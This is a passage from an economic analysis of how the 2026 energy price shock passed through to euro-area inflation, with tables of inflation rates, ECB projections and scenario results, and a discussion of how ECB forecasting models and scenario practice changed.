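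Others emphasize the similarities between the two episodes. Banerjee and colleagues found that large supply-driven rises in energy prices have had disproportionately large and lasting effects on core inflation, and that households' inflation expectations were well above central bank targets when the 2026 shock hit. In the Dutch central bank's *How energy shocks affect inflation*, Demmers, Kloosterman and colleagues (2026) add that Europe's gas stocks were fairly low. They think the size of the shock and the memory of the last one could make firms adjust prices faster, though weak demand could restrain them.

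In May, Lane expected pass-through to be milder than in 2022 but possibly stronger and faster than the historical average. If pass-through does fall between the two, estimates based on the calm years would understate it and estimates based on 2021–23 would overstate it.

The contrast between oil and gas weakened during the year. In June the United States and Iran signed a 60-day memorandum that included reopening the Strait of Hormuz. Energy prices fell, and KBC, a Belgian bank, predicted in *Economic perspectives June 2026* (2026) that the ECB's interest rate rise that month would be its only one unless fighting resumed. By 10 September European gas cost nearly 80 euros per megawatt-hour, according to Il Foglio's *The ECB raises interest rates* (2026), and the ECB raised rates again. Gas was still cheaper than in December 2021, when it averaged about 113 euros, and far below the 2022 peak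 of about 330.

The next table gives inflation since May. Figures through October come from Eurostat's *Annual inflation up to 4.0% in the euro area* (2026), and the November estimate from Xinhua's *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026).

| 2026 | Headline (percent) | Energy (percent) | Core (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3.2 | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| June | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| July | 2.9 | 10.3 | 2.5 |
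| August | 3.2 | 14.3 | 2.4 |
| September | 3.8 | 19.0 | 2.5 |
| October | 4.0 | 21.0 | 2.6 |
| November (early estimate) | 3.7 | 18.1 | 2.4 |

Energy accounts for the entire increase in headline inflation between October 2025 and October 2026. Headline inflation rose by 1.9 points, and energy's contribution to it rose by 1.97. Core inflation in November was back at its level in February, the last month before the war. In the nine months after February 2022, by contrast, core inflation rose from 2.7 to 5.0 percent.

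So far, 2022 has been a poor guide to how far an energy shock spreads, and Arce and colleagues seem right to emphasize starting conditions. The results are also evidence against the larger indirect effects in Lane's global scenario, which should appear early. Inflation in industrial goods rose from 0.6 percent in October 2025 to 1.2 percent a year later, but that is a small part of what the model implies.

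A better precedent may be 2011, which Lane mentions. Oil prices rose from about $80 a barrel to more than $120 while gas prices stayed low, and the economy had more slack than in 2022. Euro area inflation reached 3 percent that autumn, but core inflation stayed below 2 percent. Forecasters blamed their 2022 errors on the calm sample that includes these data.

It is still too early to rule out a delayed effect. Demmers and colleagues estimate that food, goods and services prices in the Netherlands start to respond four to eight months after an energy shock and can keep responding for years. They expected any broader pressure to become more visible from late 2026. Bert Colijn, a Dutch economist at ING quoted by Xinhua, thinks firms are still absorbing most of the higher energy costs in their profit margins and may only be postponing price increases. Energy inflation was also highest in October,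 which means that much of the shock is more recent than the start of the war.

### The ECB's projections during 2026

The ECB revised its projections three times in nine months. The September figures are from The Brussels Times' *ECB raises rates again as Middle East conflict drives inflation pressures* (2026).

| Projection | Headline 2026 | Headline 2027 | Headline 2028 | Core 2026 | Core 2027 | Core 2028 |
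|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| March 2026 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| June 2026 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| September 2026 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

Staff did not foresee the 2026 shock, and neither did anyone else, but their inflation forecast error for that year will be about 1 percentage point, compared with 5 for 2022. Between December and September they also raised their projection for core inflation in 2027 by 0.7 points, which means they expected higher energy costs to feed into other prices gradually. In the spring of 2022, staff were slower to expect this pass-through.

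The June projection put headline inflation at 3.4 percent in both the third and fourth quarters. Actual inflation averaged 3.3 percent in the third quarter and 3.9 percent in October and November. The energy assumption was again too low. Staff had assumed a gas price of about 48 euros for the third quarter, and the price on 10 September was two thirds higher.

The forecasts for the other components may prove too high, whereas in 2022 they were too low. Staff expected food inflation to climb to 3.7 percent by the second quarter of 2027, but in November it was 1.7 percent. They expected core inflation, which was still 2.4 percent, to reach 2.7 percent in early 2027. If neither rises much over the winter, the ECB will have overestimated pass-through, perhaps because it had just corrected its models for underestimating it.

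### New models and new uses of scenarios

Since the surge, ECB economists have re-estimated their main models on a longer sample of historical data, according to Ciccarelli and Kornprobst, who don't say whether the extra years come before or after the old sample. Recent years would add the surge itself, while earlier ones could add older oil shocks. The economists have also changed the equations. One model now has a separate channel for oil prices, and the other gives energy more scope to affect food and core prices.

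New energy models treat fuel, gas and electricity separately. They include stochastic volatility and a correction for outliers, much like the models economists developed for the pandemic months. The ECB also runs models in which pass-through changes with the state of the economy, and machine-learning models that do not assume a fixed relation between inflation and its causes. It uses these mainly to judge the risks around the central projection and to check the projection itself, which still comes from models with largely fixed coefficients.

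The bigger change is in the scenarios. ECB staff used to feed a different energy price into the same model. In 2026 they also changed the model's coefficients for the worse scenarios, so that energy costs spread further, expectations react more to current inflation and wages follow past inflation more closely. They kept pass-through below its 2021–24 level because demand was weaker. Changing the coefficients only in these scenarios is one way to use data from an extreme episode without letting that episode determine the central forecast.

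For the scenarios published in June, staff took energy prices from the options market. The severe scenario uses a price path that, based on option prices, had only a 5 percent chance of being exceeded. The table compares each scenario's inflation rate for 2027 with the baseline of 2.3 percent. The last column shows the effect of the same energy prices on their own, averaged across several ECB models.

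| Scenario | Energy price percentile | Inflation in 2027 (percent) | Difference from baseline (points) | Energy prices alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 25th | 1.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Adverse | 75th | 3.0 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Severe | 95th | 5.3 | +3.0 | +2.1 |

Stronger pass-through therefore barely changes inflation in the adverse scenario and raises it by up to about a percentage point in the severe one. The comparison is rough, because the scenarios also include weaker confidence and trade, which lower inflation, and they come from one model instead of several. But it suggests that most of the uncertainty about 2027 was about energy prices, and that the dispute over which past episode to learn from mattered mainly if energy became extremely expensive.

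The scenarios have also influenced policy. The ECB's *Economic Bulletin Issue 4, 2026* (2026) justified the June rate rise as robust across a range of them, and in September ECB president Christine Lagarde said the second rise suited all three scenarios then published. When a rate decision makes sense under both low and high pass-through, policymakers can make it without settling which is right.

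The Bank of England accepted Bernanke's recommendations. In November 2024 it set out three cases for how inflation might return to target. In the first, inflation fades as the original shocks pass. In the second, a period of weak demand is needed to bring it down. In the third, there has been a structural break in the way firms and workers set prices and wages. In 2025 the Bank began publishing numerical scenarios alongside its central projection.

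Scenarios are less helpful to someone who needs a single number, because the ECB doesn't assign probabilities to them. If a forecaster in June had given the baseline a 50 percent chance, the milder scenario 15 percent, the adverse one 25 percent and the severe one 10 percent, expected inflation for 2027 would have been 2.7 percent, 0.4 points above the baseline. Most of that difference comes from the severe scenario.
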